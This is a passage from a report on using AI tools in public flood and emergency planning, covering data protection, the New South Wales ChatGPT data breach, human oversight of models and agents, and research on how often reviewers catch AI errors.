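| Personal data, such as the evacuation register | Counts by area; names only if the task fails without them | A workspace the county controls | Planners see counts; evacuation staff see names | Delete working copies when the task ends | No |
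| Sensitive infrastructure data, such as a flood barrier's weak points | Only the parts the task needs | A restricted workspace | Named staff and the operator | Until a newer version replaces it | No |
| Confidential supplier data, such as prices and model designs | What the contract allows | A workspace closed to other suppliers | Staff who manage the contract | As the contract states | No |
| Classified threat assessments | Nothing, unless security officials have cleared the tool for that level | A classified system | Cleared staff who need the information | As the classification rules state | No |

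The limits on keeping data are hard to follow because one uploaded file can leave copies in the tool's search index, chat history, logs and backups. Training a model on the file is even harder to undo. Vought warns federal agencies that models may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them, and recommends contract terms that stop suppliers from training commercial products on agency data without express permission.

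Staff can easily overlook supplier data. An assistant that searches two competing bids for a flood model could use one firm's price to answer a question about the other's. Planners usually have no discretion over classified material. A British planner could put the public National Risk Register into an ordinary assistant, but not the classified assessment behind it.

### How harmless facts combine

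A tool can turn harmless facts into a sensitive answer, so sorting the inputs is not enough. Suppose Ashby's assistant can search the evacuation register but must never give a count below 10. A planner asks how many Millfield residents depend on powered oxygen at home, and the answer is 23. A colleague asks for the same figure excluding Weir Lane, which a flood would cut off, and gets 22. Together, the two answers reveal that one Weir Lane resident depends on powered oxygen.

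Both answers comply with the rule, but subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one person on Weir Lane uses oxygen. The lane has nine homes, and the county's public building permits show that one owner installed a backup generator last year. Anyone with the two answers and the permits can make a good guess which house has a seriously ill resident who would struggle to leave.

Rounding every count to the nearest five would change the answers to 25 and 20. These show only that Weir Lane has between one and nine oxygen users, and the county could still order roughly the right number of vehicles. But someone who asks about enough overlapping areas may be able to narrow the range again. A stricter rule would allow counts only for fixed districts, so that nobody could work out a single street's count by subtraction.

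Infrastructure data combine in the same way. A public map shows the location of a pumping station, board minutes give the week when one of its two pumps is out for repair, and the flood model gives the rainfall that would overwhelm the other. An attacker who read a summary combining these would know where and when to strike. Staff should therefore classify the output separately rather than assume it belongs to the same class as its sources.

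### What the law allows in planning and in emergencies

Two principles limit how public bodies reuse personal data. Under purpose limitation, a body that collected data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Under data minimisation, it may use no more personal data than the purpose requires. In the UK and the EU, a body also needs a lawful basis, which is one of a short list of legal grounds for using personal data.

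The UK's newest lawful basis for processing personal data, "recognised legitimate interest", took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026). Annex 1 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, sets out its conditions. One covers processing that is "necessary for the purposes of responding to an emergency", such as an event that threatens serious damage to people's welfare.

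This is of limited help to planners because the condition covers responding to an emergency, so it wouldn't cover drafting next year's flood plan. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also expects public authorities usually to rely on a different basis, "public task", as its *Emergencies condition* explains. "Necessary" means more than useful but less than absolutely essential, so a council would struggle to justify pasting names into a chatbot if a spreadsheet filter could do the job. When the emergency ends, the council needs another lawful basis to keep using the data, so it can't simply leave a rescue list in an AI workspace for the next plan.

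The Cabinet Office's *Identifying and supporting persons who are vulnerable in an emergency* (2025) recommends sharing data in stages. Before an emergency, agencies share the types of need in an area and rough numbers. As an emergency develops, they share accurate numbers for the areas at risk. They may share names and individual needs only when an incident is imminent or people need help. An AI tool can draft an emergency plan from the first-stage data.

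In the US, the Privacy Act (5 U.S.C. § 552a) covers federal agencies' files that staff can search by name or another personal identifier. An agency may keep such records only if they are relevant and necessary to its purpose, according to *Privacy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. In an emergency, an agency may disclose a record to someone who shows compelling circumstances affecting a person's health or safety, but it must send a notice to the last known address of the person the record describes, who may no longer be living there after a flood.

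The Act does not bind Ashby, which would have to follow state law. The Act also protects only US citizens and permanent residents, as the definitions in Counsel Stack's *Records maintained on individuals* show. It would not cover a foreign student on a federal evacuation list.

Purpose limitation can also be stricter for some recipients than for others. FEMA (2021) told outside partners that it could share disaster survivors' information only to prevent duplicated aid or effort, or to meet survivors' unmet needs. Yet FEMA's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records*, a notice about the same kind of records, lets other parts of DHS receive them for law enforcement, immigration and intelligence work. People who know this may withhold their details from a public body, and then no tool can include them in a plan.

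### The New South Wales breach

The Resilient Homes Program in New South Wales, Australia, offers buybacks, retrofits and relocations to homeowners in a flood-hit region. In March 2025, a contractor whose job was to assess buyback applications put applicants' data into ChatGPT, according to AAP's *Flood victims details leaked in major data breach*.

Officials told a parliamentary hearing that the contractor downloaded a large file from the programme's database and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, which broke the state government's IT policies (Butcher, 2026, *New details emerge on RA data breach*). They said the NSW Reconstruction Authority, which runs the programme, detected the file through its IT monitoring. But because the account was personal, staff had to ask the contractor for a copy, and the contractor gave them the wrong files at first.

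| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–15 March 2025 | The contractor uploads a spreadsheet with 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows |
| 7 July 2025 | The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, receives formal notice |
| 6 October 2025 | The breach becomes public, and Saffin orders an independent review |
| 26 March 2026 | The authority publishes an entry in its register of breaches |

The announcement came nearly seven months after the upload, a delay that Saffin told the hearing was not satisfactory. The NSW Reconstruction Authority first estimated in *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* that the breach might affect up to 3,000 people. Forensic analysts later put the figure at 2,031, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The file contained names, contact details, dates of birth, some health information and limited comments on people's finances. It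 held no bank details, and no passport, driving licence, Medicare or tax file numbers.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority found no evidence that a third party had seen the data and considers the risk of misuse low. This is only partly reassuring, because investigators can search the internet for leaked files but cannot easily see what happens inside a personal account. The authority's register lists the length of the exposure as "Ongoing".

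The independent review found weaknesses in governance, training and data security. The authority has since adopted a data breach policy, added guidance on AI to its privacy plan and expanded mandatory training. It has also limited manual downloads from core systems and introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. These two technical changes are probably the most important, because the contractor had already ignored a written rule. They address both the export and the upload, and the contractor would have had far less to upload without being able to export the whole file.

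### Personal accounts

The contractor broke an existing policy, but many emergency managers have no clear policy to follow. Some participants in the Aspen Digital workshops used a language model their organisation had approved, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts. Greenberg and Anderson list a lack of clear guidance as a barrier to using AI well, because it leads to missed opportunities or risks from unofficial use.

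The participants who used models unofficially said that they entered only public information, because they did not fully understand how the tools stored their data. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that they followed it is self-reported and comes from a small group. Managers in organisations that had not approved a model were less confident about what their teams were doing. Using only public information would also not have protected the resident of Weir Lane, since public building permits were part of the problem.

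Banning AI without offering an alternative may make matters worse, because planners who still have a plan to write could turn to a chatbot on their phones. Greenberg and Anderson recommend issuing a policy, even an interim one. For Ashby, a single page could name the approved assistant, show the table of data classes and give a phone number for questions about doubtful cases.

### Controls and where they fail

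Approval of an AI tool should specify which classes of data staff may use with it, because a list of approved tools does not control what they upload. The acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had permission to use ChatGPT in 2025, according to the agency. He reportedly uploaded at least four sensitive documents to the public version, including contracting material marked for official use only. Department of Homeland Security systems flagged the uploads, but only after the documents had left. Freestone (2026), in *CISA’s ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, argues that approving a tool is different from governing each action someone takes with it.

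Separate workspaces keep one project's files away from another's. Ashby might keep open data and counts in a drafting workspace and the evacuation register in a second one. Similarly, the UK government's ResilienceDirect service lets responders copy a map without its information on vulnerable people and share the copy through a link that lasts up to 24 hours. Only those who need the original map can open it. The separation fails when someone shares the wrong version or exports a file from one workspace to finish a job in another.

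A tool can also check the user's access rights and search only the files that person may open. Any mistake in those rights also affects what the tool can search. If someone gave the whole planning department access to a folder of medical forms in 2019, few people may have noticed, because few looked. An assistant that searches every folder the user can open could find the forms in response to an ordinary question about shelters. Access rights also stop protecting the information once a planner with broad access emails a summary to a colleague with less. They offer no protection if a supplier has trained the model on the restricted files, because the model may reveal details to anyone.

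Removing identifiers, such as names and addresses, lowers the risk that people could be identified but seldom eliminates it. British responders often replace an address with a Unique Property Reference Number, a code for each addressable location. The Cabinet Office recommends the numbers for matching records between organisations and says they keep "a level of obfuscation". But it also notes that Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, makes the numbers openly available. Someone who obtained a file containing them could therefore probably trace the homes. Free text can also identify people without naming them, as in a case note that mentions "the retired headteacher by the bridge".

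Output checks scan an answer for personal or sensitive information before it leaves the tool. They can miss details that become sensitive when combined, as the two oxygen counts showed, and they can miss data that are sent with the answer but not displayed. FedScoop's *A Microsoft dashboard can provide access to underlying data* (2026) describes the second problem in government dashboards built with Power BI, a tool for publishing charts. The dashboards displayed only charts, but outsiders could request the underlying records. Abigail Haddad, an independent data scientist, found nearly 50 dashboards with exposed data and sensitive-looking column names.

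At least three agencies confirmed that they had exposed personal information by mistake, including through a Utah dashboard on domestic violence assessments and a federal one for a health programme for people affected by the September 11 attacks. Investigators have found no evidence of misuse. Microsoft says that access to the underlying data is a feature and that publishers are responsible for what their dashboards contain. The exposures were not a failure of AI, but Haddad used an AI model, Claude, to help find the access point, which suggests that such gaps are becoming easier to find. A county that publishes an AI-made map of evacuation needs should check the data file behind the map as well as the map itself.

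Logs record who used which data, so they help staff investigate a breach but do not prevent it. They cover only the systems the public body controls. In New South Wales, monitoring detected the file, but officials needed months to establish whose information it contained. Logs may also not stay private. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to officials' prompts. Apart from its output records, Ashby could therefore limit its logs to the user, the time and the file names.

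Each control fails in a different way, so a county should combine several. For the evacuation register, the simplest control is probably the most useful, which is to give the drafting assistant a table of rounded counts and no connection to the register.

### Releasing data with documented exclusions

Public bodies face the same choices when they release data. The US Fire Administration, part of FEMA, launched a public file of fire incidents on 12 August 2026. Each record describes one incident in about 40 fields, including its location, cause, damage and the number of people displaced. The Fire Administration updates the file several times a week, but it used to release the data in annual batches, often a year or more after the fires.

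FEMA (2026) also names the file's intended uses, which include planning, code enforcement and reducing community risk. It lists what the file leaves out: casualty and rescue details, medical specifics, and detailed data on how fire crews responded. A planner who has this list and finds no deaths in the file knows not to conclude that nobody died. An AI tool that summarised the file without the list could easily make that mistake, so the list should go into the tool along with the data.

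Even with these exclusions, a date, a location and the number of people displaced could identify a family to anyone who has read the local news. The exclusions also prevent a planner from using the file to find out whether older residents are more likely to die in fires. That finding could determine where to install smoke alarms first.

### Who a strict boundary leaves out

Strict limits on data can hide the people a plan is meant to protect. Suppose 40 wheelchair users live in Riverside, four on each of ten streets. If the county hides every count below 10, the assistant receives a table with a blank for each street. If it reads the blanks as zeros, the draft plan will provide no accessible transport for them. Ashby could avoid this by giving the assistant the district total and marking each hidden count "1 to 9".

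Fear of breaking the law can cause similar harm. The Cabinet Office says some agencies misinterpret data protection law and hesitate to share details of vulnerable people, even during an emergency. It tells responders to first consider the harm that not sharing could cause. The ICO's *Data sharing in an urgent situation or in an emergency* cites the Grenfell Tower fire in London and the coronavirus pandemic as cases where rapid sharing could make a real difference to public safety.

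Agreeing the rules early reduces both risks. After storms cut off water supplies in Sussex, England, in February 2022, local agencies agreed how to share data about vulnerable people and which secure platform to use. They used the process that December, when some 20,000 properties lost water. The Cabinet Office doesn't report how much time the agreement saved, but the agencies did not have to negotiate one during the outage.

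Removing data can also make unfairness harder to detect. In March 2025 FEMA ended a separate set of records for equity analysis, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA kills off equity analysis records*. FEMA said the change would not harm individuals, and an agency cannot leak data it no longer holds. But without data on who receives aid, an agency will find it harder to tell whether its programmes miss particular groups.

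Looser rules would not let the county find everyone either. The Cabinet Office considers it impossible to keep a central, up-to-date list of vulnerable people, because needs change and no single agency knows everyone. It recommends listing the organisations that know them instead. Its example list includes a retirement home with 60 residents, ten of them wheelchair users, and gives the manager's phone number but no resident's name. Ashby could give its assistant a list like this, without the phone numbers, and still get a plan with the right number of vehicles. To find people who live alone and are on no organisation's list, the county would need to ask neighbours and community groups.

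## How human oversight is organised

Ashby County's record of its flood model shows that the county engineer objected that the model had not been tested in Millfield, and the director of emergency management accepted the risk for a year. Whether this was a real check or a formality depends on what the engineer knew, what evidence and time the engineer had, and what would have happened if the engineer had refused to approve the model.

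### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs knowledge of the subject and the tool, access to the evidence, enough time, authority to reject an output or stop the system, and confidence that they won't be penalised for using that authority. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes what happens when these conditions are missing. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper's cases concern decisions about individuals, but a planning office could fail in the same ways.

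In Spain's Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them without evaluating them critically. Overseeing a flood model requires knowledge of both the river and the model. A software specialist who has never seen the river could miss an implausible depth in Millfield, and so could a hydrologist who doesn't know that the model leaves out blocked culverts.

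Access to evidence was a problem in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British students' grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group also lacked the authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Ashby's engineer would have a similar problem with evidence if given only the finished map, and could judge whether it looks plausible but not whether the terrain data are out of date.

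Staff who have the authority to override an AI system also need enough time to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but they had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override it. Ashby could easily repeat this mistake. Tracing every claim in a 120-page plan would take about 60 hours, so an engineer who received the draft on Thursday morning for a Monday vote could check about a quarter of it.

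Some Polish managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used tax data to issue debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory reject a notice, but management prioritised the number issued. In planning, the penalty for rejecting an output is more likely to be informal. Colleagues will blame an engineer whose rejection of a map makes the county miss a grant deadline, but it may take decades for anyone to discover that an approved map was bad. The director could reduce this pressure by stating in writing that the county, not the reviewer, is responsible for any delay caused by a good-faith objection.

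### Four places for people in an analysis

Even a well-equipped reviewer can only check the material they are given, so a public body needs people at four points in an analysis. The table adapts the roles in *The AQuA Book* to Ashby's choice of a site for its pumping station.

| Point | Who | Question they ask | Record they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Director of emergency management, who requests the analysis | What decision will this inform, and which options are we leaving out? | Signed specification, with the acceptable margin of error |
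| Accepting the data | Planner, who runs the analysis | Do these data describe this place as it is now? | Data log: accepted, rejected or accepted with a warning |
| Checking the output | County engineer, who did not run the analysis | Does outside evidence agree, and could an error change the decision? | Review note, with tests and objections |
| Making the decision | County board | Given the result and the objections, what should we do? | Minutes, with reasons and any dissent |

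The second point is the easiest to neglect because data often come with the software. Someone at Ashby should have had to decide whether a 2019 terrain survey was still acceptable after the road embankment was built in 2022. The Government Analysis Function recommends that a suitable group or stakeholder sign off the data log, so the planner would not be deciding alone.

At the third point, the engineer should write down a rough estimate before seeing the model's answer. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that aren't urgent, because a person who has already seen a number tends to reason towards it. An estimate of "between 1.5 and 2 metres" would be enough to make the engineer question a model result of 1.1 m.

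Approving an analysis and making the decision are separate jobs. The Government Analysis Function requires the approver to review the evidence that others have checked the work, and expects the approver to challenge the analysts. In Ashby, the director could approve the ranking as good enough to use, but the board would still have to decide whether to follow it.

### Why a check at the end comes too late

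Suppose the director asks which district should get the pumping station. The planner ranks Riverside and Millfield, the engineer checks the depths, and the board votes. They may all do this well and still spend the money poorly if nobody compares the station with other measures. A $3 million station that protects 60 homes costs $50,000 a home. The same money could fit flood barriers to the doors of 300 homes at $10,000 each, which might work better where the water is shallow.

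The engineer's check would not reveal this option, because testing the ranking does not show what was left out of it. The engineer could raise it anyway, but by then the county may have paid for the study, publicly promised a pumping station and drafted the grant application. Considering the option at that stage would require new data and probably mean missing a deadline. The director could have added it in one sentence when writing the specification.

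The EDPS focuses on supervision while a system is running, which it considers the most consequential stage because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. This makes sense for a benefits decision, where an official has already decided what question to ask and the system applies it to thousands of people. In planning, each analysis tends to have its own question, so more depends on the choices made at the start. The EDPS also quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's argument that oversight must also happen "upstream", because turning a policy into code involves political choices. Ashby's equal weights for exposure and vulnerability are one such choice, and the board should set them before anyone knows which district they favour.

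### Checkpoints for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal and can use other software to do so. The emergency manager who has language models do research overnight sleeps while they work, so he can check only the results he finds in the morning. If Ashby asked an agent to update its risk assessment, the agent might download rainfall records, fill gaps in them, run the flood model, recalculate the ranking, rewrite the chapter and email it to the board. If the task took 40 steps and each had an independent 1% chance of an unnoticed error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 33%.

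Asking someone to approve every step an AI agent takes would not help much, because most people would soon be approving them without reading. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells federal staff to plan for this fatigue. It generally calls for human confirmation before an agent changes something in another system, such as by sending, publishing, spending or updating records. Staff can skip the confirmation if the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. The guide also says that agents should only be able to read and draft by default. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, also wants human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions, and regular audits of the oversight itself.

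These rules would stop the agent from emailing an unchecked chapter, but they could miss a more serious error. If Millfield's stream has no gauge and the agent substitutes data from another stream, it has sent nothing and changed no official record. Yet that choice could move the predicted depth by a metre. Planning agents therefore also need to pause after making a judgement that later steps depend on. For Ashby, three pauses would probably be enough:

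- Before running the model, the agent lists the data it used, rejected or substituted, and the planner accepts or changes them.
- Before drafting the chapter, it shows the ranking and how large an error would reverse it, and the engineer checks both.
- Before anything leaves the workspace, the director approves the text and the recipients.

The director would still choose the question before the agent started, and the agent should have no permission to change the weights.

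The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* gives the example of a looser arrangement in which the system runs by itself while people observe and step in when needed. That suits work that someone is watching. For an overnight run, the planner would depend on the log, which the Government of Canada says should be in a system the agent cannot alter. The Canadian guide also calls for a stop switch outside the agent, a named owner, and experts who occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare the results. If the owner leaves, someone must pause the agent or reassign it.

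### What EU and US rules require

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system and the public body that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the Act's article on human oversight, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

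- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

Article 14 of the Act requires two people to check a high-risk system's result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing and border control.

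The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the public body to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the body controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator.

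The two articles cover knowledge and authority well. Neither mentions protection for someone who stops a system, and neither mentions time, although "necessary support" could include it. The provision on automation bias is also weak, because people who know about the bias can still give in to it. From December 2027, these duties would cover a dispatch system used to evacuate Millfield, but not the ranking used to decide where the pumping station goes.

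The US memorandum on federal AI, M-25-21, is shorter and leaves more to the agency. For high-impact AI, it requires periodic training specific to the system and how staff use it, so a general online course on AI would not be enough. The agency must also assess its operators and provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use. The memorandum doesn't specify how long a review should take, who may stop a system or how the agency should protect that person.

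Vought also requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only when it is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. He explains in a footnote that some safety mechanisms must act at once, so waiting for human approval could cause the harm they exist to prevent. An automatic floodgate would be an example. The agency would still have to decide who oversees the gate and who answers for its failures. Planning tools rarely need to act in seconds, so their fail-safes can be simpler. Ashby's software could block the export of a map after its review date, or keep the last approved map in use until someone has checked the new one.

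### The European checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its earlier analysis into a list of practical measures, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is more specific than either set of rules, but it is a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. The EDPS wrote it for systems that affect individuals, such as one that recommends withdrawing someone's funding, so planners need to adapt it.

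| Checklist item | How it applies to planning |
|---|---|
| A procedure for escalating disagreements, with a tie-breaker | Use as written, and name the tie-breaker before a dispute starts |
| Two people independently review high-stakes decisions | Use for results that determine spending or evacuation thresholds |
| A maximum workload per shift | Set a minimum number of review hours for each plan instead |
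| Periodic tests of staff without the tool | Have staff estimate a few flood depths by hand each year |
| A record and analysis of every override | Use, and include objections that a manager rejected |
| Power to stop the whole system without reprisal | Use, and let the reviewer freeze a map or ranking |
| Appeals by affected individuals | Let residents submit evidence, since nobody sends them a decision to appeal |
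| Measured reaction times and "cool-down" periods | Rarely useful, because planning reviews take days or weeks |

The value of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. If both rely on a 2019 terrain survey that omits an embankment, both will miss the embankment. The EDPS suggests that one person review the other's decision when there is time to deliberate, and that two people judge separately in fast-moving work such as air traffic control. Planners have time to do both, so two engineers could first write separate estimates, then meet to discuss the differences.

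Override rates are easy to misread. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the tool, but reviewers who made no mistakes would also have followed it in 95% of cases if it was right that often. To tell whether officers were deferring, an auditor needs the reasons for each decision and, where possible, the outcome. A county that makes one siting decision every few years will have too few cases for a meaningful percentage, so it should rely on the reasons.

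The EDPS also warns that an institution should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work. If Ashby's engineer had to correct half the depths on every map, the county would need a better model more than another reviewer.

### When the model and the engineer disagree

Suppose Ashby's board is about to vote on the pumping station. The ranking puts Riverside ahead of Millfield by 0.65 to 0.60, and the county engineer thinks the order is wrong. The engineer claims that Millfield's exposure score is above 0.6, not 0.5, which would put Millfield ahead of Riverside. This claim can be tested against evidence, so it is easier to investigate than a general objection such as "I don't trust the model."

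The engineer objects that the March 2026 map leaves out the road embankment and that the model assumes water flows freely through the culvert beneath it. The planner records both objections, and the director stops the board from using the ranking until somebody has examined them. The March map remains available for other work, with a warning about Millfield.

US law has a formal procedure for a similar dispute, in which a community challenges its FEMA flood map. After 60 days of consultation, the community can ask for a Scientific Resolution Panel. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the panel has five experts, none of them FEMA employees, and must rule within 90 days of its formation. It must decide for either FEMA or the community on each element of the dispute and may not propose its own answer. FEMA can reject the ruling only if following it would leave a substantial flood risk unidentified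 or break the law, and it must then explain its decision in writing within 60 days. The existing map stays in force in the meantime.

Palm Beach County's *Flood Information* describes a dispute of this kind. The Florida county had identified anomalous water levels in FEMA's modelling and requested changes. FEMA refused them in January 2023, and the county asked for an independent panel.

Ashby can borrow the idea of deciding each element separately, so that a strong argument about the embankment does not lead people to accept a weak one about the culvert. But it should not require a choice between the model's answer and the engineer's. If the model gives a depth of 1.6 m and the engineer gives 2.0 m, the true depth could be 1.8 m, and sometimes the evidence will not be enough to decide.

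The embankment is easier to deal with. The planner has it surveyed, adds it to the terrain file and reruns the model. Millfield's exposure score rises to 0.58 and Riverside's does not change. The engineer was right that the map was out of date, but Riverside still leads overall, by 0.65 to 0.64.

The culvert is harder because the model cannot represent a blockage. An inspector finds it half full of silt, and the public works department has no record of clearing it, although the board approved the money in 2024. The engineer calculates an exposure score of 0.68 with the culvert half blocked, which would put Millfield ahead by 0.69 to 0.65. The planner objects that the county could simply clear the culvert, and that a $3 million station is an expensive answer to poor maintenance. The engineer replies that branches and rubbish carried by a flood can block a clean culvert within hours.

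Both have a point, so the director asks an engineer from a neighbouring county to estimate the score without seeing either figure. The outside engineer estimates 0.64, assuming a moderate amount of debris. This supports the county engineer's view that blockage matters, but it depends on one expert's assumption about debris. The director, as tie-breaker, rules that the embankment belongs in the map and that the effect of debris is unresolved. The board receives both scores for Millfield because an average would hide the disagreement.

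The board now has to choose without knowing which score is right. If the culvert stays clear, Riverside leads by only 0.01. If debris half blocks it, Millfield leads by 0.04. Choosing Millfield therefore risks less on this index, although a gap of 0.04 does not translate directly into homes or lives. The board votes four to one for Millfield, and the clerk records the decision:

| Field | Entry |
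|---|---|
| Dispute | Whether Millfield's exposure score is above 0.6 |
| Embankment | Engineer's objection upheld; score corrected from 0.5 to 0.58 |
| Culvert | Unresolved; 0.58 if clear, 0.68 if half blocked, 0.64 from the outside engineer |
| Decision | Build the pumping station in Millfield |
| Reason | Riverside's lead is negligible if the culvert is clear, and Millfield leads if it is blocked |
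| Dissent | One member preferred Riverside because more of its homes face deep water |
| Other action | Public works to clear the culvert within 30 days and report to the director |
| Reopen if | New evidence before construction puts Millfield's exposure score below 0.55 |

A different board could reasonably have chosen Riverside from the same evidence. It would then need to explain in the record why its members accepted the risk of a blocked culvert, and the record would still include the engineer's objection.

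The engineer's job provided the skills, data and access to the director needed to pursue this dispute. A Millfield resident with the same suspicion would find it much harder. In Wales, for example, Natural Resources Wales' *Challenging our flood maps* tells challengers to base their new models on its detailed local ones where these exist, and warns that it may charge for the data. Few households could build such a model. Ashby could instead accept photographs, watermarks and dated notes from residents, and have its own staff test them against the model.

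## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Ashby's engineer noticed that the flood map left out a road embankment, but the county can't count on every reviewer to catch such an error. Nobody appears to have published a catch rate (the share of an AI system's errors that reviewers find) for emergency plans or hazard maps. The closest evidence comes from experiments on hiring, lending, data labelling and military targeting, and their results differ widely.

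### Professionals with a biased AI adviser

One of the largest experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Its EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row. The applicants were members of the public who had already done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

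One group of 460 people decided without AI. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the group using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

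Participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without.

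The study measured how often people followed advice, so it doesn't give a catch rate. But it shows that people can reject a lot of advice without filtering out the bad advice. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also said they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Planners probably learn this even less often.

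### What makes people accept a wrong answer

Participants in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington deferred to AI much more. They picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They followed biased recommendations about 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Even people who thought the AI was poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions.

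Differences in design probably explain part of the gap between the two studies. The four qualified candidates in the American experiment had equal credentials, so their files gave reviewers no reason to reject the AI's choice. Applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score. A planning tool may therefore have most influence when the other evidence is nearly tied, as it was when Riverside led Millfield by 0.65 to 0.64.

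The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. This is a problem for public bodies that require a written reason for every override, because rejecting the output then takes more work than accepting it. Ashby could ask for a one-line reason whether staff accept or reject the output.

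*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' odds of following wrong AI advice were about 61% lower than the public's. For example, if 30% of the public followed such advice, about 14% of cadets would. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 19% to 81% lower).

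The cadets' training in AI and decision-making may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey. The experiment is still encouraging for planners because it suggests that deference to AI varies between groups.

Public bodies often ask suppliers for explanations of a model's output, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the right page of the board minutes would meet that condition, but three fluent paragraphs on why Millfield is low-risk probably would not. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance, which supports the EDPS's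 advice to write down an estimate first.

More accurate tools can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That isn't a reason to prefer a less accurate tool. If a better model cuts the errors in a plan from 10 to 2 while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the plan ends up with 1.4 errors on average instead of 4.

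### How far the results apply to planning

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias among engineers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their work, and three other such studies found only weak evidence of it. The 2025 survey suggests that many participants in the other experiments had no reason to check the AI. A county engineer who knows the river and will have to defend the map in public has a reason to check the AI's work.

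Reviewing a plan is also harder than the task in most of these experiments, where people see one piece of advice and accept or reject it. Those experiments test errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output. Reviewers of a plan must also avoid errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag. The assistant never found a 1987 flood, for example, and nothing in Ashby's draft would prompt the engineer to ask about it. The engineer also has to find the wrong statements in a 120-page document, where they look much like the right ones.

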